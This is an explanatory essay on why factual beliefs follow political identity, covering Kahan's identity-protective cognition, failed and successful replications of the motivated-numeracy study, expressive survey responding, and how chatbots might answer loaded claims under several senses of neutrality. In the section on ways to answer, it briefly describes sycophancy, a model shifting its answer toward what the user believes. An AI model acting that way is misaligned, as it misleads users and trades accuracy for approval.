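# Politically charged factual claims, group identity and the neutrality of AI systems

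## The question and the terms it needs

A factual claim is politically charged when accepting or rejecting it has become a mark of political membership. Familiar examples are claims about climate warming, crime levels and the honesty of elections. Researchers in psychology, law and political science have long asked why people's views on such claims follow their politics so closely. Chatbots, which run on large language models, have added the practical question of how they should respond when a user insists on such a claim and the evidence is against it.

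A user might tell a chatbot that crime is at a record high and that anyone who denies it is lying, and ask it not to give "the official line". This message may contain a factual claim (there is more crime than ever before), a value judgement (safety matters more than politicians acknowledge) and a signal of group membership (I belong with the people who say this openly). A sensible reply to one of these can be a bad reply to another.

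### What the message contains

A factual claim is a statement that evidence about the world could show to be true or false, whoever makes it. "Crime is at a record high" is one example. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for how AI models answer questions about the news, checks only claims that stand on their own, contain a single assertion and are specific enough for someone else to verify. The crime example is not specific enough. "Crime" could mean murders or all offences, in total or per head of population, in one city or a whole country, and "record" needs a starting year. A person can look up whether "there were more murders per 100,000 residents last year than in any year since national records began", and the answer is the same for a police union as for a campaign to cut police budgets.

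A value judgement is a statement of what is good, right or worth pursuing, and evidence alone cannot settle it. The crime message contains no explicit value judgement, but its writer probably thinks the government should give public safety a higher priority. The writer can hold that view whatever the murder statistics turn out to be, since someone may reasonably want more police on the street even when crime is falling.

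The message may also signal loyalty to a group. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan (2013) describes how people hold beliefs that "signify their loyalty to important affinity groups". In a passage that Econlib (2016) quotes, he says that a position on a risk or fact can acquire a recognised social meaning as a "marker of membership". The part of the message about liars fits this description well. It adds no information about crime but divides people into those who can be trusted and those who cannot. The chatbot has only the text to go on, though, and a frightened person who has just read a headline might send the same words and mean only that crime is up.

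The same structure appears on the left. A user writes that nuclear power is the deadliest energy source and that anyone who disagrees is paid by the industry, and adds that they have no interest in lobbyists' numbers. The factual claim again needs to be more precise. Deaths per unit of electricity would be a fair measure, but using it requires deciding whether to count deaths from air pollution, mining accidents and dam failures. The value judgement might be that no society should accept even a small chance of a catastrophe, or leave its nuclear waste to future generations. Opposition to nuclear power has also long been a sign of belonging to parts of the environmental movement.

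Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, describe facts and values as deeply entangled. They point out that people hold different values about which sources and methods deserve belief, and that learning what a policy does can change what a person values. They suspect that most disputes of fact are really disputes over where the facts come from and how to read them. For example, a user who rejects police statistics as "the official line" may be expressing a general distrust of the state, which is partly a matter of values. But the user may also mean that the police undercount offences, a factual claim that someone could check against hospital admissions or surveys of victims. The entanglement makes statements harder to sort, but there is still a difference between those that evidence could overturn and those it could not.

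Factual claims also differ in how conclusive the evidence is. A claim is settled when the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt among those who study it, and contested when evidence or values leave room for informed disagreement. Where to draw that line is partly a choice. In *NewsBench*, the fact-checkers label a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and label everything else "true", including claims on which there is legitimate disagreement. This avoids prematurely calling a contested claim false, but it also means that "true" sometimes only means "not clearly wrong".

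A few terms from psychology describe how a person might come to make such a claim. Motivated reasoning is handling evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than accuracy. It is called identity-protective cognition when the aim is to keep one's standing in a group that holds a certain belief. Kahan's survey article *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* describes a tendency to credit and dismiss evidence in patterns that match the beliefs prevailing in one's group. Kahan and his collaborators also proposed the broader thesis of cultural cognition, which holds that people fit their perceptions of risk and fact to their group's values. These three terms concern people who believe what they say, whereas expressive responding means showing support for one's side by stating a factual claim one does not fully believe.

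### Three ways to answer

Suppose the user's country keeps good records, and they show that the crime claim is wrong. The chatbot could defer to the claim, correct it, or correct it while respecting the value.

Deferring means accepting the claim, or letting it pass, and continuing from there. This looks respectful, because a company's software has no obvious standing to tell a citizen what to think about politics, and the citizen has said in advance that a correction is unwelcome. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) count people's autonomy in making decisions and equal respect for all viewpoints among the moral reasons for neutrality, and a defender of deference could cite both. But a principled policy of deference would be hard to tell from sycophancy, a model's tendency to move its answer towards what the user has said or what it infers the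 user thinks.

Correcting a claim means stating what the records show and that the claim does not match them. People expect this of an encyclopedia or a good reference librarian, and a user who votes, moves house or buys a gun because of a false belief may be harmed as a result. But a correction alone does not address the concern about safety that may have prompted the message.

The remaining treatment separates the factual claim from the value behind it. The chatbot would say that murders per head were higher in earlier years, that wanting safety to rank higher is reasonable at any level of crime, and perhaps what arguments there are for and against the policies that might follow from that priority. People like this option because it seems both accurate and respectful. It also has some professional backing. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed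 senior experts in fields such as journalism, intelligence analysis and law about what a neutral answer looks like, and the experts converged on a flowchart. The first step is to classify the user's prompt as purely factual, a request to argue a position, a loaded prompt with a false premise or pejorative framing, a "should" question, or something more open-ended. Each type has its own standard. A model must correct a loaded premise "without overcorrecting", and answer a "should" question with a balanced presentation that does not steer the user.

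The crime message is a loaded prompt with an unspoken "should" question behind it, so both standards apply. Telling the user that crime is nothing to worry about would be overcorrection, since it replaces the user's value judgement with someone else's. Goldfarb and colleagues do not claim that their definitions are the only or best ones. An obvious weakness of the approach is that the chatbot has to guess which value lies behind the claim and can guess wrong. A user who treats the claim as part of their group identity may also take the correction as a rejection, even if the rest of the reply is kind.

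### Wanting strongly and asserting strongly

The pull to defer comes partly from how much the user seems to care. Two things that are easy to confuse here call for different responses.

Preference intensity is how much a person wants an outcome, as distinct from which outcome they want. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with two couples deciding after dinner whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music on the radio or chat. Three of the four have a preference but don't much care. Mr Smith cares a great deal, because he is too tired to concentrate on bridge. Most people would agree that his wish should count for more than one vote in four. Democratic theory has a harder version of the same problem, in which a majority that hardly cares outvotes a minority that cares intensely. According to reading notes on his *Preface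 to Democratic Theory* at adambrown.info, the political scientist Robert Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve it. But everyone in this debate accepts that the strength of a wish is at least relevant.

Insistence is repeated or forceful assertion that something is so. Suppose the couples settle on the movies and then disagree about when the film starts. Mr Smith says eight o'clock, then repeats it more loudly. Raising his voice gives the others no reason to think that the film starts at eight, although his tiredness did give them a reason to skip bridge.

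The mathematics of voting makes the same point more exactly. Jury theorems, which study when groups reach correct decisions, apply only to judgements that can be correct or incorrect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. In the oldest of them, from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows. If voters differ in reliability, the best procedure gives them different weights, and as the philosopher and economist Franz Dietrich notes, the best weights for independent votes between two options are log-likelihood ratios. In the simplest case, where a person is right with probability *p* whichever answer is true, the weight is

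*w* = log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of about 2.2 (using natural logarithms), someone who is right 60 per cent of the time gets about 0.4, and someone who does no better than chance gets zero. The formula does not include how much a voter wants a particular answer or how loudly they argue for it. Repetition adds no weight either, because the theorem needs independent judgements and a person who makes the same assertion five times has supplied only one. Insistence may sometimes reflect private knowledge, such as that of a police officer who knows her station fails to record assaults, but then the knowledge should count rather than the insistence.

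The user's evident distress is therefore a good reason for the chatbot to spend more of its reply on safety and what might improve it, but not a reason to revise the number of murders. Likewise, any discussion of energy policy should take the anti-nuclear user's fear of a catastrophe seriously, but that fear doesn't change the number of deaths.

### Four senses of neutrality

Developers who want to avoid taking sides usually describe the goal as political neutrality. This means not favouring a political side, but people tend to disagree about what it means beyond that. Philosophers who argue about whether governments should be neutral have had the same trouble. *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle* observes that most of them seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality but are confused about what it is. At least four senses of the term matter for a chatbot.

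| Sense | What has to be equal | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral procedure | The rule the system applies, whichever side the claim comes from | The chatbot holds the crime claim and the nuclear claim to the same standard of evidence |
| Balanced content | The room and care each side gets within a reply | Asked whether a city should hire more police, the chatbot writes one paragraph for and one against |
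| Equal approval | How well people on each side like the reply | Supporters and opponents of more police rate the same reply equally highly |
| Equal outcomes | The effect of the replies on each side | After a year of such conversations, neither party has lost more supporters than the other |

Goldfarb and colleagues' flowchart is a neutral procedure. It treats neutrality as a property of the prompt and the response together, so an answer that argues for one side can still be neutral if the user asked for that. But neutral motives are not enough to make a procedure neutral. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten (2012) describes a government that gives the majority religion official status to lend the state authority, without any view on whether the religion is true. The policy clearly favors one religion, even though the intention is neutral between them. Similarly,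 a developer with no partisan motive might tell a chatbot to accept whatever most of its users believe, and the chatbot would then side with the majority even when the majority was wrong.

Balanced content is attractive largely because it is easy to recognise. In the version that Stray and colleagues use, the reply gives each side one short paragraph and closes with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. This format suits the question of whether to hire more police. Applied to whether murders reached a record, it produces false balance, which presents a settled factual claim and its denial as if the evidence for them were comparable. Fisher and colleagues call this danger "both-sidesism". A chatbot can also look balanced while saying little of substance. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the example of a long reply that lists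 facts about both sides, avoids any evaluation and concludes that the matter "remains a significant debate".

Equal approval judges a reply's neutrality by how readers respond to it, not by its text. Stray and colleagues write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the approval that a reply earns from the two sides of an issue. They first discard any reply if another scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. The remaining replies form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral reply is the one on it with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three replies score (0.8, 0.4), (0.65, 0.65) and (0.5, 0.5). The second and third both have no gap, but both sides approve of the second more, so the second is the neutral reply. The definition rules out replies that are even only because both sides dislike them equally. Stray and colleagues designed it for questions of value, such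 as whether to tax carbon, and not for questions like whether the climate is changing. They concede that approval is not the same as truth. They hope that readers will disapprove of misleading arguments and so push replies towards accuracy, but they leave whether this happens as an empirical question.

Equal outcomes is the most demanding sense and probably the least attractive. Fisher and colleagues note that the consequences of an action are uncertain, so nobody could easily tell whether a system had achieved equal outcomes. Stray and colleagues raise a deeper objection to a related ideal, an AI that never persuades anyone of anything political. Such an AI would have to hide the facts most likely to change users' minds.

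Equal outcomes can also conflict with a neutral procedure. Suppose a hundred users from each side each bring one factual claim to the chatbot in a week, and thirty claims from one side are false but only ten from the other. Which side has the thirty may well change with the week's news. A chatbot that applies the same standard to everybody will correct thirty claims from one side and ten from the other. To make the totals equal, it would have to leave twenty false claims from the first side uncorrected or find fault with twenty true claims from the second.

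## How group identity shapes what people take to be fact

On a politically charged claim, the people who get the facts wrong are mostly on one political side. Carelessness alone would not explain this, since careless readers should be found in every party. One common explanation is that the public understands too little science, so many people rely on intuition or believe whoever misleads them. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, call this the science comprehension thesis. They contrast it with their own identity-protective cognition thesis, which holds that people can follow the evidence well enough but conflict between groups gives them a reason not to. Better science teaching should reduce the disagreement if ignorance causes it, but not if group loyalty does.

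### How a fact becomes a badge

In Kahan's explanation, group identity starts to shape belief when a question of fact becomes a badge of membership. Kahan and colleagues think this is rare. Americans of different politics agree that antibiotics work against bacterial infections and that governments do well to run fire and police services, but they disagree about climate change, gun control and the storage of nuclear waste. A fact can become a badge by accident or because someone deliberately makes it one. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres say that conservative think tanks and political elites politicised global warming before ordinary people took up the issue.

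Once a factual belief has become a mark of group membership, people who openly disagree with their own group about it risk losing the trust of their peers, their good name in the community and perhaps some income. The owner of a hardware shop in a conservative farming town would run these risks by saying that fossil fuels are warming the planet dangerously, as would an employee of an environmental charity who said that engineers can safely bury nuclear waste deep underground.

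People lose almost nothing by being wrong about the fact itself. One person's shopping, voting and talking have no measurable effect on the climate, so the shop owner will live with the same weather whatever he believes. If he is wrong about the wholesale price of nails, however, he loses money. He therefore has a strong incentive to agree with his neighbours about the climate and hardly any to be right about it.

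In the last step of Kahan's account, people weigh evidence by what accepting it would do to their standing. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre 2024) quotes a passage in which he says they do this "unconsciously". The shop owner sincerely finds a climate study weak if accepting it would set him against his friends. This takes no special talent, because people know roughly what their friends think, but someone who is good with evidence can also find arguments for the group's position that most members would never come up with. Kahan and colleagues see no reason why such a person should feel less social pressure, so they predict that the best reasoners will be the most divided.

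Kahan and his co-authors conclude that this way of handling evidence can be rational for each person but disastrous for everyone together. If all citizens of a democracy do it, they will be slow to agree on facts they all need, whatever their values. The researchers call the result a "tragedy of the science communications commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding one more animal. Understanding the problem does not solve it, because if the shop owner alone changes his mind, he still loses his friends and still can't change the country's climate policy.

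As Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note, "rational" in this argument refers only to what serves a person's interests, and a belief held for the sake of a good social life may still be irrational in the light of the evidence. They also doubt that holding such a belief always serves the person's interests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scepticism about vaccines became a sign of membership in some conservative groups in the United States, and acting on it could be fatal. So Kahan's argument is strongest for beliefs like those about the climate, where a person's own mistake does them no harm, and much weaker for beliefs about what to put in one's body or whether one's house will flood.

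Party is also only a rough guide to which group a person cares about. In his work on cultural cognition, Kahan places people on two scales of values, from hierarchy to egalitarianism and from individualism to communitarianism. According to Kahan and colleagues, most disputes about environmental and technological risks, and the one about guns, set hierarchical individualists against egalitarian communitarians. The first group tends to be conservative and the second liberal, but people with strong values of either kind are often not very partisan.

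### What an unbiased reasoner would do

Anyone who accuses others of giving evidence too little weight needs a standard for the right weight. Kahan takes his from Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief. In its simplest form,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds express how likely a person thought the claim was before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds express how likely they should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a report supports the claim that murders in a city fell last year. If such a report is four times as likely to appear when murders fell as when they did not, the likelihood ratio is 4.

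Ann has no opinion about the city and starts at odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 4 gives her odds of 4 to 1, so she should now give the claim a probability of 4/5, or 0.80.

Beth also starts at 1 to 1, but everyone in her group says crime is out of control, and accepting the report would put her at odds with them. She decides the authorities would have published the same thing whatever had happened. That gives the report a likelihood ratio of 1, so her probability stays at 0.50. Her motive has changed how much weight she gives the evidence, which Kahan calls identity-protective cognition.

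Carl has no such motive, but people he has generally found reliable have told him for years that murders are rising, so he starts at odds of 1 to 9. He gives the report its full weight, which brings him to odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13 (about 0.31).

| Reader | Starting odds | Likelihood ratio used | Probability after one report | Probability after three independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
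| Ann | 1 to 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Beth | 1 to 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Carl | 1 to 9 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.88 |

Carl and Ann still disagree after reading the same report, although neither has made a mistake, so persistent disagreement does not prove motivated reasoning. Judged by final opinions alone, Carl looks more biased than Beth because he ends up further from Ann. A friend or a chatbot could not tell from a single message whether Carl or Beth wrote it. The difference matters because more good evidence would change Carl's mind but not Beth's.

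In real cases, even watching how people's views change over time would not settle the matter. Reports often draw on the same data, so three of them may provide little more evidence than one. People also disagree about how far to trust a source, and someone who has seen the police manipulate their figures could honestly put the likelihood ratio near 1.

Kahan also distinguishes identity protection from confirmation bias. A person with confirmation bias discounts evidence because it contradicts what they already believe, and group loyalty plays no part. In identity protection, loyalty to a group shapes both the person's earlier belief and the weight they give to new evidence. The two will then match, though neither causes the other. To detect the effect of loyalty, a researcher has to keep the evidence the same and change only what it means for the group.

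### One table with two meanings

The motivated numeracy experiment used a single set of numbers to test how group identity shapes what people take to be fact. In spring 2013, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for Kahan and colleagues. The researchers measured where each person stood between liberal Democrat and conservative Republican. They also tested numeracy, meaning both skill with numbers and the habit of using it, with word problems scored from 0 to 9. The average score was 3.7.

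Each participant then saw one of four versions of a table about a fictional study. In one version the study compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not:

| | Crime went down | Crime went up |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 |

The question was whether crime was more likely to fall or to rise in cities with the ban. The right comparison is between proportions, because 298 cities had a ban and only 128 did not. Crime fell in 223 of the 298 cities with the ban, or 74.8 per cent, and in 107 of the 128 cities without it, or 83.6 per cent, so the cities with the ban did worse. Most people instead take one of two shortcuts, both of which make the ban seem to work. They compare the 223 cities with the ban where crime fell with the 75 where it rose, or with the 107 cities without the ban where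 it fell.

In another version the researchers swapped the two column headings but kept the numbers. Crime then fell in 25.2 per cent of the cities with the ban and 16.4 per cent of the others, so the ban appeared to work, but both shortcuts led to the opposite conclusion. The remaining two versions used the same numbers to show whether a rash got better or worse in patients who had or had not used a new skin cream. Few people have political views about skin cream, so these versions measured how well participants could read the table when politics was not involved.

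Across all four versions, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. When the data were about the skin cream, more numerate people did better, as one would expect. Of those in the top half for numeracy, 48 per cent were right, compared with 75 per cent of those in roughly the top tenth. Democrats and Republicans did equally well.

When the table was about a gun ban, only 57 per cent of the most numerate tenth read it correctly, and success depended on whether the right answer suited the person's politics. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who had solved seven numeracy problems with people who had solved three. Among liberal Democrats, the more numerate were 32 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban reduced crime. When it showed that the ban increased crime, their advantage was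 only 11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Among conservative Republicans, the more numerate had a 21-point advantage when the table showed that the ban increased crime, and only a 3-point advantage when it showed that the ban reduced crime.

The gap between the parties was wider among people who were good with numbers. Partisans were more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, by 25 percentage points if they had low numeracy and by 45 if they had high numeracy. This 20-point difference made the study famous, and it contradicts the science comprehension thesis, which predicts a narrower gap among highly numerate people.

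However, the estimate had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, an earlier working paper draft by Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, reports a z-statistic of 2.17 for the corresponding regression term, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. A result this close to the threshold needs checking in new samples.

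### What happened when others tried it

In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) count four early attempts to replicate the finding as successes. Kahan and Ellen Peters repeated the original study themselves in 2017 with 1,596 people. Washburn and Skitka tested 1,347 people on guns, health care reform, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. Khanna and Sood ran three studies on gun regulation, and Nurse and Grant asked 504 Australians about climate change.

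Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, most of them British. They kept the skin cream and replaced the gun ban with a strict immigration policy that might reduce or increase radicalisation among recent immigrants. They used Kahan's two scales of values instead of party affiliation. Before seeing the table, every participant spent about ten minutes researching medicine or immigration policy online, which the researchers hoped would encourage careful thought. It doesn't seem to have helped much, as only 43 per cent read the table correctly.

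Participants read the immigration table better when it suited their values, although the evidence for this was fairly weak (*p* = 0.03 on one scale and 0.04 on the other). But the gap was no wider among more numerate participants. The estimated effect of numeracy on the gap was close to zero on both scales (*p* = 0.72 and 0.87). Connor and colleagues ran out of money before reaching their planned 1,600 participants, and they calculated that they could reliably detect only an effect about twice as large as the partisan effect they found, so they could have missed a small numeracy effect. Their numeracy test was also fairly easy (the average score was 5.4 out of 7), which makes it hard to identify highly numerate people.

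*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, did not reproduce the effect. Sample size is a less plausible explanation here, because the study had enough statistical power to stand a good chance of detecting the effect. The researchers had also committed to their hypotheses before collecting the data. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list a 2022 study by Lind and colleagues among the others that did not find the effect.

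The most persuasive test so far is probably the one in Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a large probability sample, drawn at random from the American population rather than from people who had signed up for online surveys. They tested five contentious issues, so the result did not depend on the gun debate alone. People again read a table more accurately when it agreed with their politics. But the more numerate participants were more accurate whether or not the table agreed with their politics, as one would expect from the science comprehension thesis.

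In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, participants judged evidence in line with their attitudes. Numeracy made no significant difference to the size of this bias, but the statistical evidence was too weak to rule one out. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, and the two parties did almost equally well on all of them. This is surprising for such politicized topics, and it suggests that even the basic partisan effect does not appear on every politically charged question.

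### Prior beliefs, and Kahan's reply

Carl's case raises a difficulty for all of these experiments. Republicans and Democrats differ in what they already believe about guns as well as in their loyalties. A Republican who misreads a table whose figures support gun bans may be protecting his place in the group, or he may just expect bans to fail. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) and *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2022) are among the critiques that Glüer-Pagin and Spectre credit with showing that prior belief is a confound in Kahan's design, meaning that it varies along with identity and could produce the same results.

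Carl's low starting odds could affect his answer even though participants had to say what the table showed, not whether gun bans work, because prior beliefs can affect how carefully people do arithmetic. A shopkeeper is more likely to recount the money when the till is £500 short than when it is right. Likewise, people who expect bans to fail will double-check a table that seems to favour bans and accept one that doesn't. This habit is not especially political, and it is often sensible.

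Expectations may have influenced the answers in the original data. An average participant with no leaning to either party was 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed the opposite. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected a gun ban to be ineffective. If so, expectation affected the answers about as much as party did among the less numerate.

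Kahan replies that prior beliefs are not a real alternative to his explanation. As Glüer-Pagin and Spectre quote him, the motivation to hold beliefs that suit one's identity is a "third variable" that causes both a person's earlier belief and their weighing of new evidence. On this view, the Republican expects gun bans to fail because he is a loyal Republican, and his reading of the table agrees with that expectation for the same reason.

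That may well be true, but the experiment cannot show it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that these experiments do not allow anyone to tell whether a prior belief came from motivated reasoning or is perfectly rational. The Republican might have got his expectations by loyally refusing to consider the alternatives, or from decades of ordinary evidence that happened to come from Republican sources. The best evidence on Kahan's side comes from Stagnaro and colleagues, whose study also did the most damage to his claim about numeracy. They controlled for participants' prior beliefs and still found that people read congenial tables more accurately. Prior beliefs therefore don't seem to account for the whole partisan effect, although a survey can measure them only roughly, and some of the remaining effect could come from beliefs that the questions missed.

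Kahan has responded to critics who could not reproduce his results, in part by repeating the study with Peters. *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a post on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, responds to Ballarini and Sloman, who said they had failed to replicate the effect. It argues that researchers must ask whether the new result is statistically different from the original. This is a fair objection to Ballarini and Sloman's study, because a sample of 55 participants provides little evidence against the original result. The objection does not address the large studies that Persson and colleagues and Stagnaro and colleagues published years later.

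### Where the motivation enters

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre raise a different problem. They argue that even if the numeracy effect were real, it would not be evidence of motivated reasoning.

Suppose a liberal and a conservative, both good with numbers, see the version of the table in which the ban reduced crime but both shortcuts suggest that it increased crime. The liberal is alarmed because the table seems to prove her wrong, so she does the sum properly and finds that the ban worked. The conservative likes what he sees at first glance and moves on, wrongly believing that the ban increased crime. If enough people behave like this, liberals and conservatives who are good with numbers will disagree more than those who aren't. People who are bad with numbers may be just as alarmed, but they can't do the sum. This is how Kahan and colleagues explain their results.

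But neither of these two did what Beth did. The liberal gave the evidence the weight it deserved, and the conservative never found out what the evidence was. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre call this "motivation to reason", as distinct from motivated reasoning. The conservative cannot have recognised the threatening answer and held back his skills to avoid it, as commentators have sometimes claimed, because he would have had to do the calculation to recognise the threat.

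The explanation also has a gap. Numerate people do the calculation for the skin cream, where neither answer threatens them, so the absence of a threat can't explain why the conservative skips it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that on a political topic people may avoid calculating because they fear what they might find, much as some people avoid news sources that will annoy them. Philosophers disagree about whether such avoidance is irrational. Some argue that a person can be at fault for ignoring evidence that was easy to get. Others would say that the conservative's belief fits the evidence he has, and that his only failing is laziness.

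If the conservative has only stopped reasoning too early, he might accept the right answer once somebody shows him that 25 per cent is more than 16, whereas Beth would respond to the same percentages by asking who had paid for the study.

### What survives

Partisan gaps in factual belief are well documented. Experiments also provide decent evidence that people on both the left and the right read data more accurately when the data suit their side. Guay and Johnston's 2022 study, which Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later re-examined, found "little evidence" that conservatives are more prone to this bias than liberals.

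Such gaps are less common than the attention they get suggests. Pennycook and colleagues asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 scientific and pseudoscientific statements that people in a pilot survey had considered politically divisive. Republicans and Democrats gave very similar answers on most of them, and the clearest division was on climate change. They present this as a challenge to theories that treat politics as central to beliefs about science. The result is also roughly what Kahan should expect, since he thinks few facts ever become badges of group membership.

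The claim that reasoning skill widens the gaps is much more doubtful. Surveys do show something like this on a few issues. Kahan and colleagues cite studies in which the Americans with the best grasp of science were the most polarised over climate change and nuclear power. But such surveys cannot show whether skill makes people handle evidence in a more partisan way, because well-informed people may also know better what their party thinks and have read more of its arguments. In two experiments, Pennycook and colleagues told participants to evaluate arguments about climate change in a partisan way, and the more sophisticated participants were, if anything, less polarised than the others.

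Researchers disagree about the remedy. Kahan and colleagues argue that teaching science and critical thinking is valuable but will not end disputes of this kind, and that the only cure is to stop facts from becoming badges of group identity. Pennycook and colleagues recommend more science teaching, because basic scientific knowledge was the most consistent predictor of accurate beliefs across their 17 statements. Connor and colleagues think both are worth trying. The newer experiments give little support to the fear that teaching would widen partisan gaps, though they do not show that it would close them.

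## Whether people believe what they insist on

The owner of the hardware shop may sincerely think that the climate isn't warming, as the theory of identity-protective cognition predicts. But he could keep his friends and customers just as well by saying so without believing it. His survey answers and his messages to a chatbot would be the same either way.

Expressive responding is giving an insincere survey answer to support one's side. For example, someone might say that Barack Obama was born abroad while knowing that he was born in the United States, or knowing that they have no idea. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, distinguish this from sincere beliefs that people enjoy expressing, so a person who believes that Obama was born abroad and likes saying so is not responding expressively in this sense.

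This possibility casts doubt on much of the evidence that partisans disagree about facts, because most of it comes from surveys. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) gives an example from 1988. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent under Ronald Reagan, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats said in a national survey that it had improved, against more than 80 per cent of strong Republicans. Under Bill Clinton, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to report that the budget deficit had shrunk.

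### Paying for accuracy

A small payment for correct answers should lead partisans to give the true answer if they know it and are only showing support for their side. Those who believe the false answer will still give it, because they expect to be paid for it.

Prior and colleagues tried this in two surveys of representative American samples during George W. Bush's presidency, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey had five questions on matters such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance, with a time limit to stop people looking up the answers. Some participants earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004, or $2 in 2008. The researchers called an error congenial if it suited the person's party, so a Democrat who put unemployment too high under Bush made a congenial error and a Republican who did so made an uncongenial one.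 Their measure of partisan bias was the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial errors:

without payment: 39.6 − 28.1 = 11.5 points

with payment: 34.8 − 28.7 = 6.1 points.

In the 2008 survey, asking people to be as accurate as they could reduced bias about as much as the money did. Neither had much effect on people who knew little about politics. The reduction came from well-informed people, who were the most biased group when nothing encouraged them to be accurate. This is what one would expect if they knew the right answers or could easily have worked them out. Some of the wide gaps between well-informed partisans in ordinary surveys may therefore be gaps in what they are willing to say.

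John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber published a similar result the same year in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. They scored answers by how well they suited each party and measured the gap between Democrats and Republicans as a percentage of the scale. According to Malka and Adelman, the average gap in their first experiment fell from 11.8 to 5.3 per cent when correct answers earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. In the second, it fell from 14.5 to 5.8 per cent when the researchers paid people for correct answers, and to 2.8 per cent when they also paid people for choosing "don't know". Almost half the answers in that condition were "don't know".

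Many people therefore seem to have been aware of their own ignorance. But this is different from lying, and the last figure makes expressive responding look more common than it is. Suppose everyone is sincere, and people who don't know the unemployment rate guess that it is worse when the other party is in power. The gap between the parties is 14 points. The researchers then offer money for "don't know", half the people on each side take it, and the researchers give all of them the same neutral score. If those who switch are typical of their party, the gap halves to 7 points, even though nobody was insincere. The comparison group in the second experiment had no "don't know" option, so this probably explains some of the fall.

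### A question anyone can answer by looking

Ignorance is a much less plausible explanation for a wrong answer when a photograph shows the right one. In January 2017 Donald Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, showed 1,388 American adults a photo of Trump's crowd and one of the visibly larger crowd at Obama's inauguration. They asked half the participants which photo had more people. Among those who had voted for Trump, 15 per cent chose the emptier one, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3 per cent of people who had not voted.

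The figure for non-voters gives a rough idea of how many people click on the wrong photo by accident. Most of the remaining 12 points must come from people who saw the right answer and gave the wrong one, perhaps to support Trump or to annoy the researchers. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* reports a later study in which Republicans again chose the wrong photo more often than Democrats.

The 15 per cent figure may understate the willingness to misreport. Schaffner and Luks asked the other half of their sample which picture came from which inauguration, and 41 per cent of Trump voters got it wrong. A Trump voter who honestly thought the fuller picture showed Trump's inauguration had no reason to deny that it was fuller. If 41 per cent of the Trump voters asked to compare the crowds made the same mistake, the 15 per cent who gave the wrong answer were about a quarter of the rest. But some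 of the 41 per cent may also have answered wrongly to show support for Trump, so a quarter may be too high. Even if it is right, most Trump voters who had a motive to give the wrong answer didn't.

### Rumours and the 2020 election

Most politically charged claims are harder to check than the size of a crowd in a photograph. In *Telling The Truth About Believing The Lies?* (2018), the political scientist Adam Berinsky asked Republicans about the rumour that Obama is a Muslim, and Democrats about the rumour that members of the federal government knew about the 9/11 attacks in advance. He tried several ways to discourage insincere answers without paying people, such as asking them to set their feelings aside, but none had a detectable effect.

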